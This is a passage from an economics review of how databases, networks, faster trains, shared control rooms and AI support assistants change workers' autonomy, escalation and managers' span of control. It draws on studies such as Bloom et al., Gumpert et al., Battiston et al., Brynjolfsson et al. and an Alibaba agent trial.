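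| Plant manager's autonomy, in standard deviations | ERP | 0.192 | 0.087 |
| Plant manager's autonomy, in standard deviations | Network | −0.188 | 0.090 |
| Workers' autonomy, probit coefficient | Design software | 0.915 | 0.411 |
| Workers' autonomy, probit coefficient | Network | −0.367 | 0.225 |
| Plant manager's span of control, in logarithms | Design software | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| Plant manager's span of control, in logarithms | Network | −0.016 | 0.058 |

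Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with networks, as the model predicts. The two effects are almost the same size, so a firm with both would give its plant managers about as much autonomy as a firm with neither. The number of computers per employee had no clear relationship with plant managers' autonomy, as one would expect if computers make it easier both to find information and to ask others for help.

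Networks reduced the chance that workers mostly set their own pace and tasks by an estimated 4 percentage points, but this effect was not statistically significant. It passed the looser 10% test in several alternative versions of the analysis, and the 5% test when the analysis covered only who set the pace of work. In the abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) write that communication technologies decrease autonomy for both workers and plant managers. The estimates support this claim for plant managers, but only weakly for workers.

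Design software raised the same chance by about 10 percentage points and was associated with roughly 28% more people reporting to the plant manager, or about two more in a typical plant. Both estimates are statistically significant, but on average only 3% of firms in the data had the software, equivalent to about 18 of the 614 firms in the analysis of workers' autonomy. A few unusual plants could therefore strongly influence the results.

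The estimated effect of networks on the span of control is close to zero, as the two-level rule with an exponential density predicts. But the margin of error runs from about 12% fewer direct reports to 10% more. That range also includes the slight widening predicted by Garicano's 2000 model, as well as substantial narrowing, so the estimate can't distinguish between these possibilities.

All the effects on plant managers are small. Bloom and colleagues calculated the effect of a 60% increase in the use of each technology, which was about the gap between Europe and the United States in computing and communications equipment per hour worked. For ERP, that increase is about 20 percentage points and would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.038 standard deviations. A 60% increase in the use of networks would lower it by 0.040. Bloom and colleagues call the ERP effect substantial because it matches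 the effect of a 38% rise in the proportion of graduates. But education also has a small effect in these data, since even doubling the proportion of graduates is associated with only 0.07 standard deviations more autonomy.

The two-level rule also implies that workers should lose autonomy when ERP makes it easier for their plant manager to acquire knowledge, because consulting her then takes fewer resources. Bloom and colleagues derive the same prediction from an extended model with separate decisions about production and about the business, which also predicts that she should have a narrower span of control. The data support neither prediction. The estimated effect of ERP on workers' autonomy is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.224, and the estimated effect on the span is slightly positive. The estimate for workers is too imprecise to count heavily against the model, but nobody has confirmed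 with these firms that workers' autonomy depends on the resources needed to consult their manager.

### Whether the technology caused the difference

Bloom and colleagues compared different firms rather than the same firms before and after they installed the technology. The differences they found therefore reflect arrangements that firms may have developed over years, which suits a model of how firms design jobs. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the technology changed the jobs or firms with certain kinds of jobs were more likely to buy it.

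One of their secondary results illustrates the difficulty. They had no direct measure of how many plant managers headquarters supervised, so they used whether the firm had more than one plant. Firms with ERP were about 12 percentage points more likely to have several plants, which fits the prediction that headquarters can supervise more plant managers if those managers are better informed. But firms with networks were 13 points more likely to have several plants, and the obvious reason is that a firm with several plants has more use for lines between them. Such a firm also has more use for a common database, so the ERP result may have the same explanation.

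To study plant managers' autonomy, Bloom and colleagues looked for differences in technology that were unrelated to how firms divided up decisions. SAP, the leading ERP company, began in Walldorf, Germany, and firms nearby tended to adopt ERP earlier. The researchers therefore used a firm's distance from Walldorf to predict whether it had ERP, in a sample of 161 firms in continental Europe that excluded subsidiaries of multinationals. Distance predicted whether a firm had SAP's system but not whether it had another company's, and it was unrelated to firm size, skills, personal computers or networks. This makes it less likely that distance reflects some general difference between regions.

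For networks, Bloom and colleagues used the price of a leased line, which varied across countries partly because governments had opened their telephone markets to competition at different speeds. A high price should matter most in industries that depend heavily on networks. If networks centralise decisions, plant managers in those industries should have more autonomy in countries where lines are expensive, such as Poland, than in countries where they are cheap, such as Sweden. The researchers found this pattern.

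Both methods gave effects in the expected direction, but the sizes are hard to believe. The effect of ERP on plant managers' autonomy rose from 0.19 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the effect of networks went from −0.19 to −2.77. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in the technology data had hidden part of the ERP effect, or that decentralised firms found it harder to agree on a common system. A weak link between the instrument and the technology could also explain such large estimates. Economists often want an F-statistic of at least 10 for that link, and squaring the ratio of each coefficient to its standard error gives about 5 for the distance and 3 for the line prices. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the links are weaker than they would like. When they used both instruments together, the network effect was no longer significant. The results make it somewhat more plausible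 that ERP gave plant managers more autonomy, but the estimated size of that effect is unreliable, and the causal evidence on networks is even weaker.

### Other reasons why decisions move

Even if the technologies moved decisions up or down, they may have done so for reasons other than making it easier to know things or ask others. Bloom and colleagues compared their results with the predictions of three other explanations.

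The first is automation. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers mainly take over routine tasks. Suppose a worker handles 80 of every 100 tasks and his manager handles the other 20. If a machine takes over the 30 most routine tasks, the worker is left with 50 of the remaining 70, and his share falls from 80% to 71%. He has no reason to learn any of the manager's 20, because the machine hasn't made them easier to learn or more common. If design software worked this way, it would reduce workers' autonomy, but Bloom and colleagues found that it was associated with more autonomy. Few firms used the software, so this is only modest evidence against automation. In any case, automation explains little about networks.

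Coordination offers a more direct contrast, because it can reverse the prediction about communication. In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) consider employees who each see something about their own task that their colleagues don't. For example, a team writing one module of an operating system may discover that the customer needs something unusual. If the team changes its module and the other teams don't hear of it, the modules won't fit together. A firm with poor communication may therefore do better to make everyone stick to the original plan.

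In a simple case with two employees, each in charge of one task, the best response to local conditions is to make a share

φ / (φ + β(1 − q))

of the adjustment they call for. Here φ is the importance of adapting to local conditions, β is the importance of fitting in with the other task, and q is the chance that the colleague understands a message about the change. If fitting in is three times as important as adapting and no message gets through, the employee should make only a quarter of the adjustment. If nine messages out of ten get through, she should make 77% of it. Better communication thus gives employees more freedom, since they can tell one another what they have changed. Dessein and Santos also find that it can lead firms to give people broader jobs.

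If coordination is the main explanation, ERP and networks should both increase plant managers' autonomy, because both help them coordinate without going through headquarters. Networks reduced autonomy, which is evidence against this explanation. Bloom and colleagues also checked whether the effects differed in firms where coordination should matter more: multinationals, firms in several industries, and firms with headquarters and plant in different places. They found no significant differences. But the standard errors on these comparisons are around 0.17, almost as large as the main effects, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

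The remaining account starts from the fact that people in a firm may want different things. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from actual control over the decision. A boss with the right to decide will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate actually controls the decision. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein shows that a boss may do better to let the subordinate decide than to ask him for the information, as long as their aims aren't too far apart. If asked, the subordinate may shade his report to get the decision he prefers. Ricardo Alonso, Dessein and Niko Matouschek extended this reasoning in 2008 to divisions that need to coordinate. Even then, division managers can sometimes do better by talking to each other than by reporting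 to headquarters, if each cares enough about the other's results.

In these theories, headquarters delegates partly because it knows less than the plant manager. A technology that keeps headquarters better informed, whether a network or a database, should therefore move decisions from the plant manager to headquarters. These theories explain the negative effect of networks as well as Garicano's model does, but they don't explain the positive effect of ERP unless ERP also changes what headquarters can check.

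Canice Prendergast showed in 2002 how that could happen. If a firm can measure results better, it can reward a manager for good ones and leave the decisions to her. If it can only watch more closely how she works, it has less reason to delegate. According to George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, on-board computers gave American trucking companies less reason to delegate by letting them see how carefully drivers drove. An ERP system records a plant's output, sales and costs, so it could lead a firm to delegate more.

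To test this, Bloom and colleagues controlled for the share of a plant manager's pay that came from bonuses and, separately, for how much pay rose on promotion. The effects of ERP and networks hardly changed. This counts against the idea that ERP worked through pay, but headquarters doesn't need bonuses to use better figures. It can let a plant manager choose her own suppliers and still step in if the system shows the following week that costs are too high. She would then report more autonomy to an interviewer, even if she had learned nothing about suppliers from the database.

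## Faster trains and shared control rooms

Firms choose whether to install a network, but not when a railway opens. New high-speed lines in Germany and France shortened the trip to headquarters from some firms' sites but not from others. In the control rooms of Greater Manchester Police, a queue for emergency calls determined whether the two people handling an incident could talk face to face.

These three cases provide better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of manufacturers with and without networks, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because nobody recorded which questions people asked or what share of problems they settled alone. The rail studies measure whom firms employed and where, and the police study measures how fast people worked.

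### One chief executive for two sites

In Garicano's model, a firm can hire as many problem solvers as it needs. *Firm Organization with Multiple Establishments* (Gumpert, Steimer and Antoni, 2019) instead assumes exactly one chief executive, who has one unit of time for questions from all the firm's sites. A question from a distant site takes more of her time than one from headquarters. The rest of the model is close to Garicano's exponential case, except that managers also know everything their workers know.

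Suppose n₀ workers at headquarters pass up a share p₀ of their problems, and n₁ workers at the other site pass up a share p₁. If nobody stands between them and the chief executive, her time runs out when

n₀h₀p₀ + n₁h₁p₁ = 1

where h₀ and h₁ are the costs of asking at the two sites. The firm should divide her time so that an extra minute is worth the same at both.

A minute of her time is worth the training it saves. A worker who gets an amount t of her time can pass up a share t/h of his problems, and training him to solve the rest costs k ln(h/t) times his wage. Giving him a little more of her time therefore saves training costs at the rate k/t times his wage. This rate doesn't depend on h, so if wages are equal, every worker should get the same amount of her time, however far away he is.

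With ten workers at each site, each worker gets 5% of the chief executive's time. If h is 0.2 at headquarters and 0.3 at the distant site, workers pass up 25% of their problems at headquarters and 17% at the distant site. If a faster train then cuts the distant site's h to 0.2, its workers learn less and also pass up 25%. Helping them takes the same share of the chief executive's time as before, so nothing changes at headquarters.

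But the distant site has become cheaper to run, so the firm will want to produce more there. If the site grows from 10 workers to 15, the chief executive's time is divided among 25 people instead of 20. Each gets 4% of her time, and workers at both sites can pass up only 20% of their problems. Workers at headquarters therefore have to learn more, even though their own communication links to her haven't changed.

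The firm can also hire middle managers to answer questions on site, but their salaries are worth paying only where the site is large enough or far enough away. A middle manager at one site leaves the chief executive more time for the other, which then has less need of its own middle manager. The German data fit this pattern. Among firms with several sites that changed their number of management layers from one year to the next, 49% did so only at headquarters, 42% only at the other sites, and 9% at both.

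A faster train therefore reduces the connected site's need for middle managers by making the chief executive easier to reach, but increases that need by helping the site grow.

### What German firms did when the trains got faster

German firms with more distant sites have more layers of management. Doubling the distance to the farthest site is associated with the same increase in layers as 14% higher sales. Firms choose where to put their sites, though, so this correlation could have many causes.

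To better isolate the effect of distance, Gumpert and colleagues used three high-speed routes that opened between 2002 and 2006. The fastest trip between Cologne and Frankfurt fell from 135 minutes to 76, between Hamburg and Berlin from 135 to 90, and between Ingolstadt and Nuremberg from 66 to 30. The researchers counted a site as connected if its trip to headquarters became at least 30 minutes shorter, which rarely happened without the new routes. They compared each connected site with other firms' sites in the same county and year whose trips hadn't changed. If a new line also brought better suppliers or changed local wages, it would affect both groups. Firms could see where the tracks were going but didn't know when the trains would start running, and the Nuremberg route opened three years late.

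Travel time corresponds only loosely to h, the time a manager spends on each question in Garicano's model. A manager who takes the Cologne line to visit a site saves nearly two hours on the round trip. That is about 12 minutes per question if she answers ten questions there, but nearly two hours if she answers only one. When the worker travels to headquarters instead, the faster train saves his time but not hers, so h stays the same.

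The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the share of pay that goes to engineers, technicians, managers and everyone else above the lowest layer.

| Where | Non-managerial employees | Layers of management | Managerial share of pay, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected site | +6% (2) | +0.004 (0.008) | −0.2 (0.2) |
| Headquarters | −1.5% (1.8) | +0.019 (0.015) | +0.7 (0.3) |
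| The firm's other sites | −0.3% (1.8) | +0.009 (0.008) | +0.5 (0.2) |

Connected sites grew, but their management hardly changed. Gumpert and colleagues suggest that easier access to the chief executive reduced the need for local managers, while growth restored it. They couldn't test this by holding site size constant, because the trains also affected size. They therefore identify only the total effect of a shorter trip, which would also be zero if the trains had no influence on local management.

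A comparison between industries favours their explanation. The researchers split the firms by how often employees in each industry said they had to solve unforeseeable problems. In the more predictable industries, connected sites didn't grow significantly, and the managerial share of pay there fell by 0.6 percentage points. The model predicts this fall where growth doesn't hide the direct effect. However, the fall disappears under another classification of managers.

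The changes at headquarters and at the other sites are more surprising, since neither had grown. At headquarters, managers' share of pay rose by 0.7 percentage points, and by 1.1 points in firms with at least two other sites. In those firms, headquarters also added layers. The firm's unconnected sites spent more on managers too, even though their own journey to headquarters had not become shorter. These changes are small, given that managers account for well over a third of pay at the average site, and the headquarters result is only marginally significant when standard errors are calculated more strictly. But if each site dealt with headquarters separately, there would be no reason to expect changes at headquarters or the unconnected sites.

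When several sites share a chief executive, a faster train to one site can affect the others. If that site grows and takes up more of her attention, the others have to find more of their answers locally. The same could happen in a company where several teams of AI agents take their questions to one expert. Suppose one team gets a better tool for reaching the expert and responds by running more agents. The other teams' agents will then need more knowledge, or someone else to ask, and a study of only the first team would miss this.

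Faster trains also make it easier to check up on a site, so the effects could come from monitoring rather than from answering questions. Gumpert and colleagues favor the second explanation because the effects came almost entirely from less predictable industries, where connected sites grew by about 12% and headquarters added layers. In predictable industries, headquarters didn't change. This is reasonable evidence, but unpredictable work may also be what chief executives most want to check in person, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out monitoring.

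### French headquarters and their affiliates

In France, high-speed trains shortened managers' trips between headquarters and affiliates. Charnoz, Lelarge and Trevien (2017), in *Communication Costs and the Internal Organization of Multi-Plant Businesses*, followed French corporate groups from 1993 to 2011, while the high-speed network spread from Paris towards Lille, Marseille and Strasbourg. They compared affiliates in the same area whose headquarters were in different places. Suppose two offices in Marseille belong to groups run from Paris and Toulouse. A new line to Paris shortens the trip to headquarters for only the first office, while any boost to the local economy reaches both. As a check, they also looked at places that got a fast train only because they lay on the way to a large city.

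They estimate that the trains added about one production job at the average service affiliate that benefited and moved about one managerial job from it to headquarters. In retail, trade and manufacturing, the gain was about a fifth of a production job. In manufacturing and business services, production labour costs also fell by around half the cost of one production job.

That fall in costs is the closest either rail study comes to evidence about what workers know. Charnoz and colleagues took from Garicano the idea that an affiliate far from headquarters needs workers with more skill, who cost more, and that it can manage with less skill when travel gets faster. But pay is a rough guide to knowledge, and an affiliate may spend less on production workers for other reasons.

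Faster trains could also make affiliates larger without anyone asking headquarters for help. A local manager may want to build an empire or lead a quiet life, and because headquarters can't easily see what he is doing, it gives him less money and fewer staff. A faster train lets headquarters send someone to visit more often, so the affiliate can safely grow. Charnoz and colleagues treat this theory and the cheaper supply of headquarters services as complementary. Their design identifies the effect of travel time on jobs, whichever of the two produced it.

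They also considered how a shorter trip to one affiliate would affect the rest of the group. A group short of money or managers should move them to the sites that are cheapest to run, at the expense of the others. If the group isn't short of either, the other sites should be unaffected. According to Gumpert and colleagues, the French researchers found effects beyond the connected affiliate, though in Germany the other sites gained managers without losing workers.

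Shorter trips were associated with operating margins about half a percentage point higher for whole corporate groups in most industries, an estimate that Charnoz and colleagues call descriptive. They also calculate that if a perfect communication technology made distance irrelevant, the average remote affiliate would have about four more production jobs in business services and two more in manufacturing. They regard these figures as upper limits on what better internal communication could achieve.

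The managers in this study had telephones and email throughout, and video calls spread during the same years. Shorter journeys still changed where firms put their staff, most of all in services, where much of what people need to pass on is hard to write down. The managers evidently couldn't learn or teach the same things as well from their desks as they could on visits.

### Two people and one emergency call

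*Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2020) could look at this more closely, because the people it studied always had an electronic channel but could only sometimes talk face to face as well. When somebody rang Greater Manchester Police, a call handler entered the details in a computer log. A radio operator then read the log and chose an officer to send. The handler knew things about the call that the operator needed, but the operator wasn't the handler's superior and the handler wasn't escalating a problem.

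Between November 2009 and January 2012, these staff worked in four buildings around Manchester. Each operator covered the neighbourhoods near her building, but handlers took calls from anywhere, and each call went to the handler who had been free longest. An operator therefore got some incidents from handlers in her own room and others from handlers elsewhere in the city. The handler and operator were in the same room for about a quarter of the nearly one million incidents. Some rooms had more handlers than others, so the researchers adjusted for the room and the hour. After this adjustment, incidents where the two shared a room looked like the rest.

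When the handler and operator shared a room, the operator assigned an officer about 2% faster, and the officer arrived about 2% sooner, or 24 seconds for a typical response of 20 minutes. The handler took 2.5% longer to become available for another call. Handlers were unavailable for an average of 69 seconds after an incident, so this added less than two seconds. These averages include incidents that the two never discussed, so a conversation that did take place must have delayed the handler by much more.

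The gain was larger where the operator had more need of help or the handler more reason to give it:

- It was about 10% for very urgent incidents and close to zero for routine ones, according to the researchers' own summary, Microeconomic Insights' *Face-to-Face Communication in Organizations*.
- It was larger when the operator was busy or generally slow, and smaller when calls were coming in fast and the handlers were busy.
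- It was larger for pairs of the same sex and similar age, and for those who had often worked together.
- It was larger when their desks were close. Sitting at opposite ends of the room was no better than sitting in different buildings.
- It vanished in the month of the handler's performance review.

The police judged handlers partly on how quickly they became available again, and those who took longer were less likely to get a promotion or a pay upgrade. Unlike Garicano's problem solvers, the handlers helped less when helping could damage their record.

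In 2012 the police moved all the handlers to one building and the operators to two others. Pairs who had once shared a room were then no faster than other pairs, which suggests that sharing a room had made them faster, rather than some similarity between them. The separation slowed the response to suspected violent crimes by 8%, or about a minute for the median case.

Battiston and colleagues had to infer the conversations because nobody recorded them. Handlers spent the extra time after they had filed the incident, when they were most likely talking to the operator. They took no longer over the log, and the opening line of their description was no longer than usual, which suggests that they weren't just writing better logs because the person who would read them was watching. The study identifies the effect of being able to talk in person as well as electronically. It can't separate the effects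 of hearing the other person, seeing them and getting an instant reply, so a telephone might have worked nearly as well. It also measures speed, not whether the operator sent the right officer.

### Why the log wasn't enough

Sending the log to another building cost nothing extra, and operators could also message the handler, but the log could be hard to use. Some entries were unclear or left out a detail. Others contained far more than an operator needed to choose an officer, and not in the order she would like. She could search the log, look through police databases or ring the caller back, but it was often quicker to ask the handler, who had just been on the phone and could tell her the two or three things that mattered.

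A person who gets a question from an AI agent can be in the same position if the agent attaches its whole record of the task. A short summary helps only if the agent can tell which details this person needs. The handlers who helped most had often worked with the same operator, so they may have been good at judging which details the operator needed. Battiston and colleagues think they were also more willing to help someone they knew.

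A better channel doesn't have to mean more communication. In the model that Battiston and colleagues use, the handler chooses how much effort, x, to put into helping the operator, and tries to minimize

1/(s₁ − x) + ω/(s₂ + πx)

The two fractions are the average delays at the handler's desk and the operator's, including time spent waiting. Spare capacity, s₁ for the handler and s₂ for the operator, is the rate at which each can deal with incidents minus the rate at which incidents arrive. ω is the weight the handler gives to the operator's delay, and π is how much the operator gains from each unit of the handler's effort.

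If s₁, s₂ and ω are all 1, both delays are 1 when the handler gives no help. When π is 4, his best choice of x is about 0.17, which raises his own delay to 1.2 and cuts the operator's to 0.6. If the channel becomes four times as effective, raising π to 16, he reduces x to 0.15. The operator's delay still halves, to 0.29, and his own falls slightly. He has already removed most of her delay, so he uses part of the improvement to get back to his own calls. But if π is 4 and he gives her delay only a quarter of the weight of his own, he doesn't help her at all.

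## An AI assistant in customer support

The police radio operators depended on call handlers who had other calls to take, whereas software that suggests answers can help every worker at once. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies a large company that gave such software to its customer support staff. Fewer customers then asked to speak to a manager, as one would expect if the assistant made knowledge easier for front-line staff to get.

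### A gradual rollout

The company sells business software to small American firms. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by text chat. The company sends each chat to whoever is free. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and staff spend most of that time working out what is wrong.

The assistant followed each chat, suggested replies to staff and linked to the company's technical documents, but it couldn't write to customers. It was an early system based on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. Its maker had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best staff. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. Staff followed about 38% of the suggestions it made.

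Most of the rollout happened in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, so staff got the assistant at different times, even within the same team. In October 2020, about 5% of a typical team had it, and by January 70% did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each person's results before and after getting the assistant with those of coworkers who didn't have it, allowing for experience. Their data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 people, 1,636 of whom got the assistant. Managers chose who went first and may have favoured their stronger staff, but the estimated gains were at least as large when the analysis used the date each team first got access instead of each person's own date.

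Staff using the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The newest staff also gained the most, and those with more than a year in the job solved no more than before. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Chat quality fell slightly among the best and most experienced staff.

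*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of AI suggestions for support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found that the suggestions disrupted the work of top performers. The suggestions improved the conversations but didn't solve more of the customers' problems.

### Fewer requests for a manager

Before the American company introduced the assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. The assistant reduced these requests by almost a quarter, to roughly 4.5%. The requests fell gradually and seem to have fallen more for less skilled and less experienced staff, though the estimates for separate groups are noisy.

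Garicano's model predicts that workers refer a smaller share of problems to their superiors when the cost of knowledge falls. At such low rates, the model predicts a fall of about a quarter if the net cost of knowing also falls by a quarter. But customers' requests for a manager are an imperfect measure of how often workers escalate problems. A worker can ask a supervisor for help without the customer knowing, and a customer can demand a manager when the worker has already given the right answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on actual escalations. Requests also miss most failures, since staff left about 18% of chats unresolved, three times the share in which a customer asked for a manager.

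Friendlier conversations could explain part of the fall. The assistant's maker had trained it to favour replies that express empathy, and customers' messages became friendlier by half a standard deviation. The share of chats that staff resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The fall fits the prediction, but a count of the problems workers escalated would be stronger evidence.

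It's also debatable whether the assistant made it easier to acquire knowledge or easier to ask for help. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) lists the customer support study among cases where people do the work and ask an AI for help with harder problems. The staff may have become less autonomous if the assistant counts as a problem solver, because they got help in most chats, but they became more autonomous if it counts as part of their own knowledge, like a manual.

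When technical failures made the assistant unavailable, staff who were used to it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The gain was small after one month of use and larger after three. Staff who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start showed this gain, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. This suggests that staff had learned some of the knowledge the assistant provided, though the estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and they cover only the length of chats.

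The assistant also saved the most time on problems that staff saw only now and then. Payroll, taxes and account access made up half of all chats, and the assistant shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14% and the rarest tenth of chats by 11%. Staff already knew the common answers, and the assistant had seen too few examples of the rarest problems. This looks much like extending a worker's knowledge a little further along Garicano's line of problems.

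### When the AI answers first

In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent answer some customers of its shopping site Taobao on its own. It randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the agent alongside their ordinary chats, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

The AI agent received only chats about standard problems, which made up about 6% of the total. A monitoring program, rather than the agent itself, handed a chat to the worker if the question went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. The worker could also step in earlier. The table compares the 11,069 chats that began with the agent to similar chats that people handled from beginning to end.

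| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Program handed over a question beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

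The agent therefore had an autonomy of 35% on problems that Alibaba had picked as suitable for it, or about 2% of all chats. Newer models would probably finish a larger share. Finishing a chat doesn't always solve the problem. Across the whole experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Customers whose chats the agent finished came back about as often as those who dealt only with a person, but they gave lower ratings, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute to the agent's communication style.

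It is less clear whether the remaining cases were harder for the workers who received them. The chat lengths in the table include the agent's part, so if a question took 19% longer after a handover, the agent's failed attempt may account for the extra time, and the worker may have spent no longer than usual. The agent may also have failed on the questions that would have taken a person longest anyway, a difference that matching similar chats didn't capture.

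Frustrated customers were clearly harder to help, since they came back more often and gave much lower ratings. Yet workers put less effort into these chats. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, and did less to find information or offer solutions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing a conversation that had already gone badly. Alibaba also paid workers a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but paid them by volume for chats handed over to them. That gave them less reason to make an effort after any handover, but it doesn't explain why they made the least effort for frustrated customers.

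The program usually handed over frustrated customers late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and their customers were less unhappy afterwards. In Garicano's model, a problem doesn't change between the machinist and the supervisor. But a customer who has received three useless answers is harder to help than one who has received none, so an AI agent should escalate earlier than the worker's time per question alone would suggest. Somebody has to notice the trouble early, though, and watching chats takes a worker's attention even when no question arrives.

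Despite this extra duty, the supervising workers did slightly better on their ordinary chats. They finished them 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because they switched away from each customer less often.

Commercial products try to make handovers easier by passing on the conversation history or a summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce as examples, and points out that sending the context doesn't show that the person has understood it. The Manchester radio operators had the same problem with their logs.

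### How an assistant could narrow the span of control

The American company gave an assistant to staff it had already hired. In the long run, a firm with such an assistant might hire people who know less, as Xu and colleagues predict. The span of control can then narrow for a while, as it can when AI helps the experts. They call the lower hiring requirement deskilling, although no worker in their model loses knowledge.

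In their model, problems are equally common at every level of difficulty from 0 to 1. Workers can solve problems up to level x, and experts can solve all of them. The assistant covers a share r of the problems that a worker can't solve alone. The worker can't judge these answers, so an expert spends time v checking each one, and with probability e finds a mistake and has to explain the solution. The rest of the problems go to the expert as usual. If an explanation takes h, the average time an expert spends on a problem beyond the worker's own knowledge is

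H = r(v + eh) + (1 − r)h

A worker costs the firm a basic wage, w, plus mx²/2 for knowledge, where m is the price of knowledge. The most profitable level of knowledge is

x = H(½ + w/m)

Without an assistant, H equals h. An assistant worth having lowers H and leaves m unchanged, so it has the same effect on the firm's choice as a fall in the cost of asking. This assumption reverses the usual prediction. If the assistant instead made it cheaper for workers to acquire knowledge themselves, m would fall, x would rise, and each expert could serve more workers.

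Suppose h is 0.8 and w is half of m, so that x equals H. Without the assistant, workers solve 80% of problems, and each expert can serve 6.25 workers. Now suppose an assistant covers half of the remaining problems and gets one answer in eight wrong, and each check takes 0.1. H falls to 0.5. If the firm keeps the same workers, each expert can serve ten. But the firm makes more profit by hiring workers who can solve only half of the problems themselves. Experts then have to check or answer the other half, so each can serve only four workers.

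The span narrows at first only if workers originally solved more than half of the problems alone. It widens again as the assistant improves. If the assistant covered 90% of the problems beyond the workers' knowledge and made no mistakes, each expert could serve about seven workers. Even an assistant that made no mistakes and needed no checks would reduce the span to about 4.2 if it covered only half of those problems.

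The prediction of a narrower span depends on problems being evenly spread, because each lesson the firm drops then produces as many new questions as the last. At the American company, 16 topics accounted for over 90% of chats, which is closer to Garicano's assumption that common problems dominate. This concentration and the evidence that staff learned from the assistant make a narrower span less likely there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't see whether the company later hired less skilled people, so their study doesn't test the prediction.

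### Who will learn to answer the exceptions

Unlike the supervisors in Garicano's 2000 model, real experts often start with the routine work, and Garicano worries that AI will take it away.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains how AI could lead firms to train fewer juniors. The economist Gary Becker observed that firms hesitate to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the person afterwards. Professional firms recover the expense by having juniors do useful work while they learn. For example, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews and pay her less than she brings in. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for her training. It may then hire fewer juniors, and years later fewer people will be able to answer the hard questions or notice when the AI is wrong.

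In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such training remains worthwhile by comparing what a fully trained person produces with the help of AI to what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If a trained lawyer produces 300 with AI and the AI alone produces 100, the ratio is 3 and the guarantee holds. If better AI raises these figures to 360 and 150, she produces more, but the ratio falls to 2.4 and the guarantee no longer holds. Below e, training gets shorter and the firm has less knowledge to sell to its juniors, so further advances in AI could end the arrangement.

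A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose an apprentice has no money, can't promise to pay later, and works unpaid for T years until she can produce X a year. She could leave at any time and live on what she already knows. To keep her, the master has to release his knowledge slowly enough that waiting is always worth as much as leaving. If both discount the future at a rate r per year, she can produce Xe^(−r(T−t)) after t years, and her work during training is worth

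XTe^(−rT)

to the master at the start. This is largest when T = 1/r, or five years at a discount rate of 20%. She then begins at X/e, about 37% of what she will eventually produce. If AI alone produces less than that, it doesn't compete with even her earliest work. If it produces more, she has to start at a higher level, which leaves less to teach her in exchange for her labour.

AI can strengthen apprenticeships as well as weaken them. Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI raises both the minimum a junior needs to know to be useful and the most a trained person can produce, and that the effect on apprenticeships depends on which rises faster. He also suggests that juniors could repay their training by working for lower pay afterwards, governments could subsidise the training, or universities could prepare students to start at a higher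 level.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, estimates how much the loss of training could slow economic growth. In his model, juniors pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts. If AI took over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth in US output per person would be about 0.05 percentage points lower, and if it took over 30%, about 0.35 points lower. Ide presents these figures as rough illustrations, which leave out any new ideas that AI might produce and assume that juniors learn something from every task they lose. An assistant for experienced workers could make up part of the loss by supplying what they never learned as juniors, but it could also give juniors less reason to learn.

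Hiring data somewhat support the worry. Ide cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Neither figure shows whether anyone has become worse at handling exceptions. In his essay, Garicano called the hiring data the weakest type of correlation, and he told the writer Yascha Mounk that AI so far seemed to assist more workers than it replaced.

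The customer support study is evidence against the worry, at least where AI advises people and leaves the work to them. New staff learned faster with the assistant, and they kept some of what they had learned when it failed. They also left at a rate about 40% lower in the first six months, although the company may have favoured people it expected to stay. These juniors still handled every routine problem themselves. At Alibaba, the AI agent handled some routine chats alone, but too few for the workers to lose much practice.

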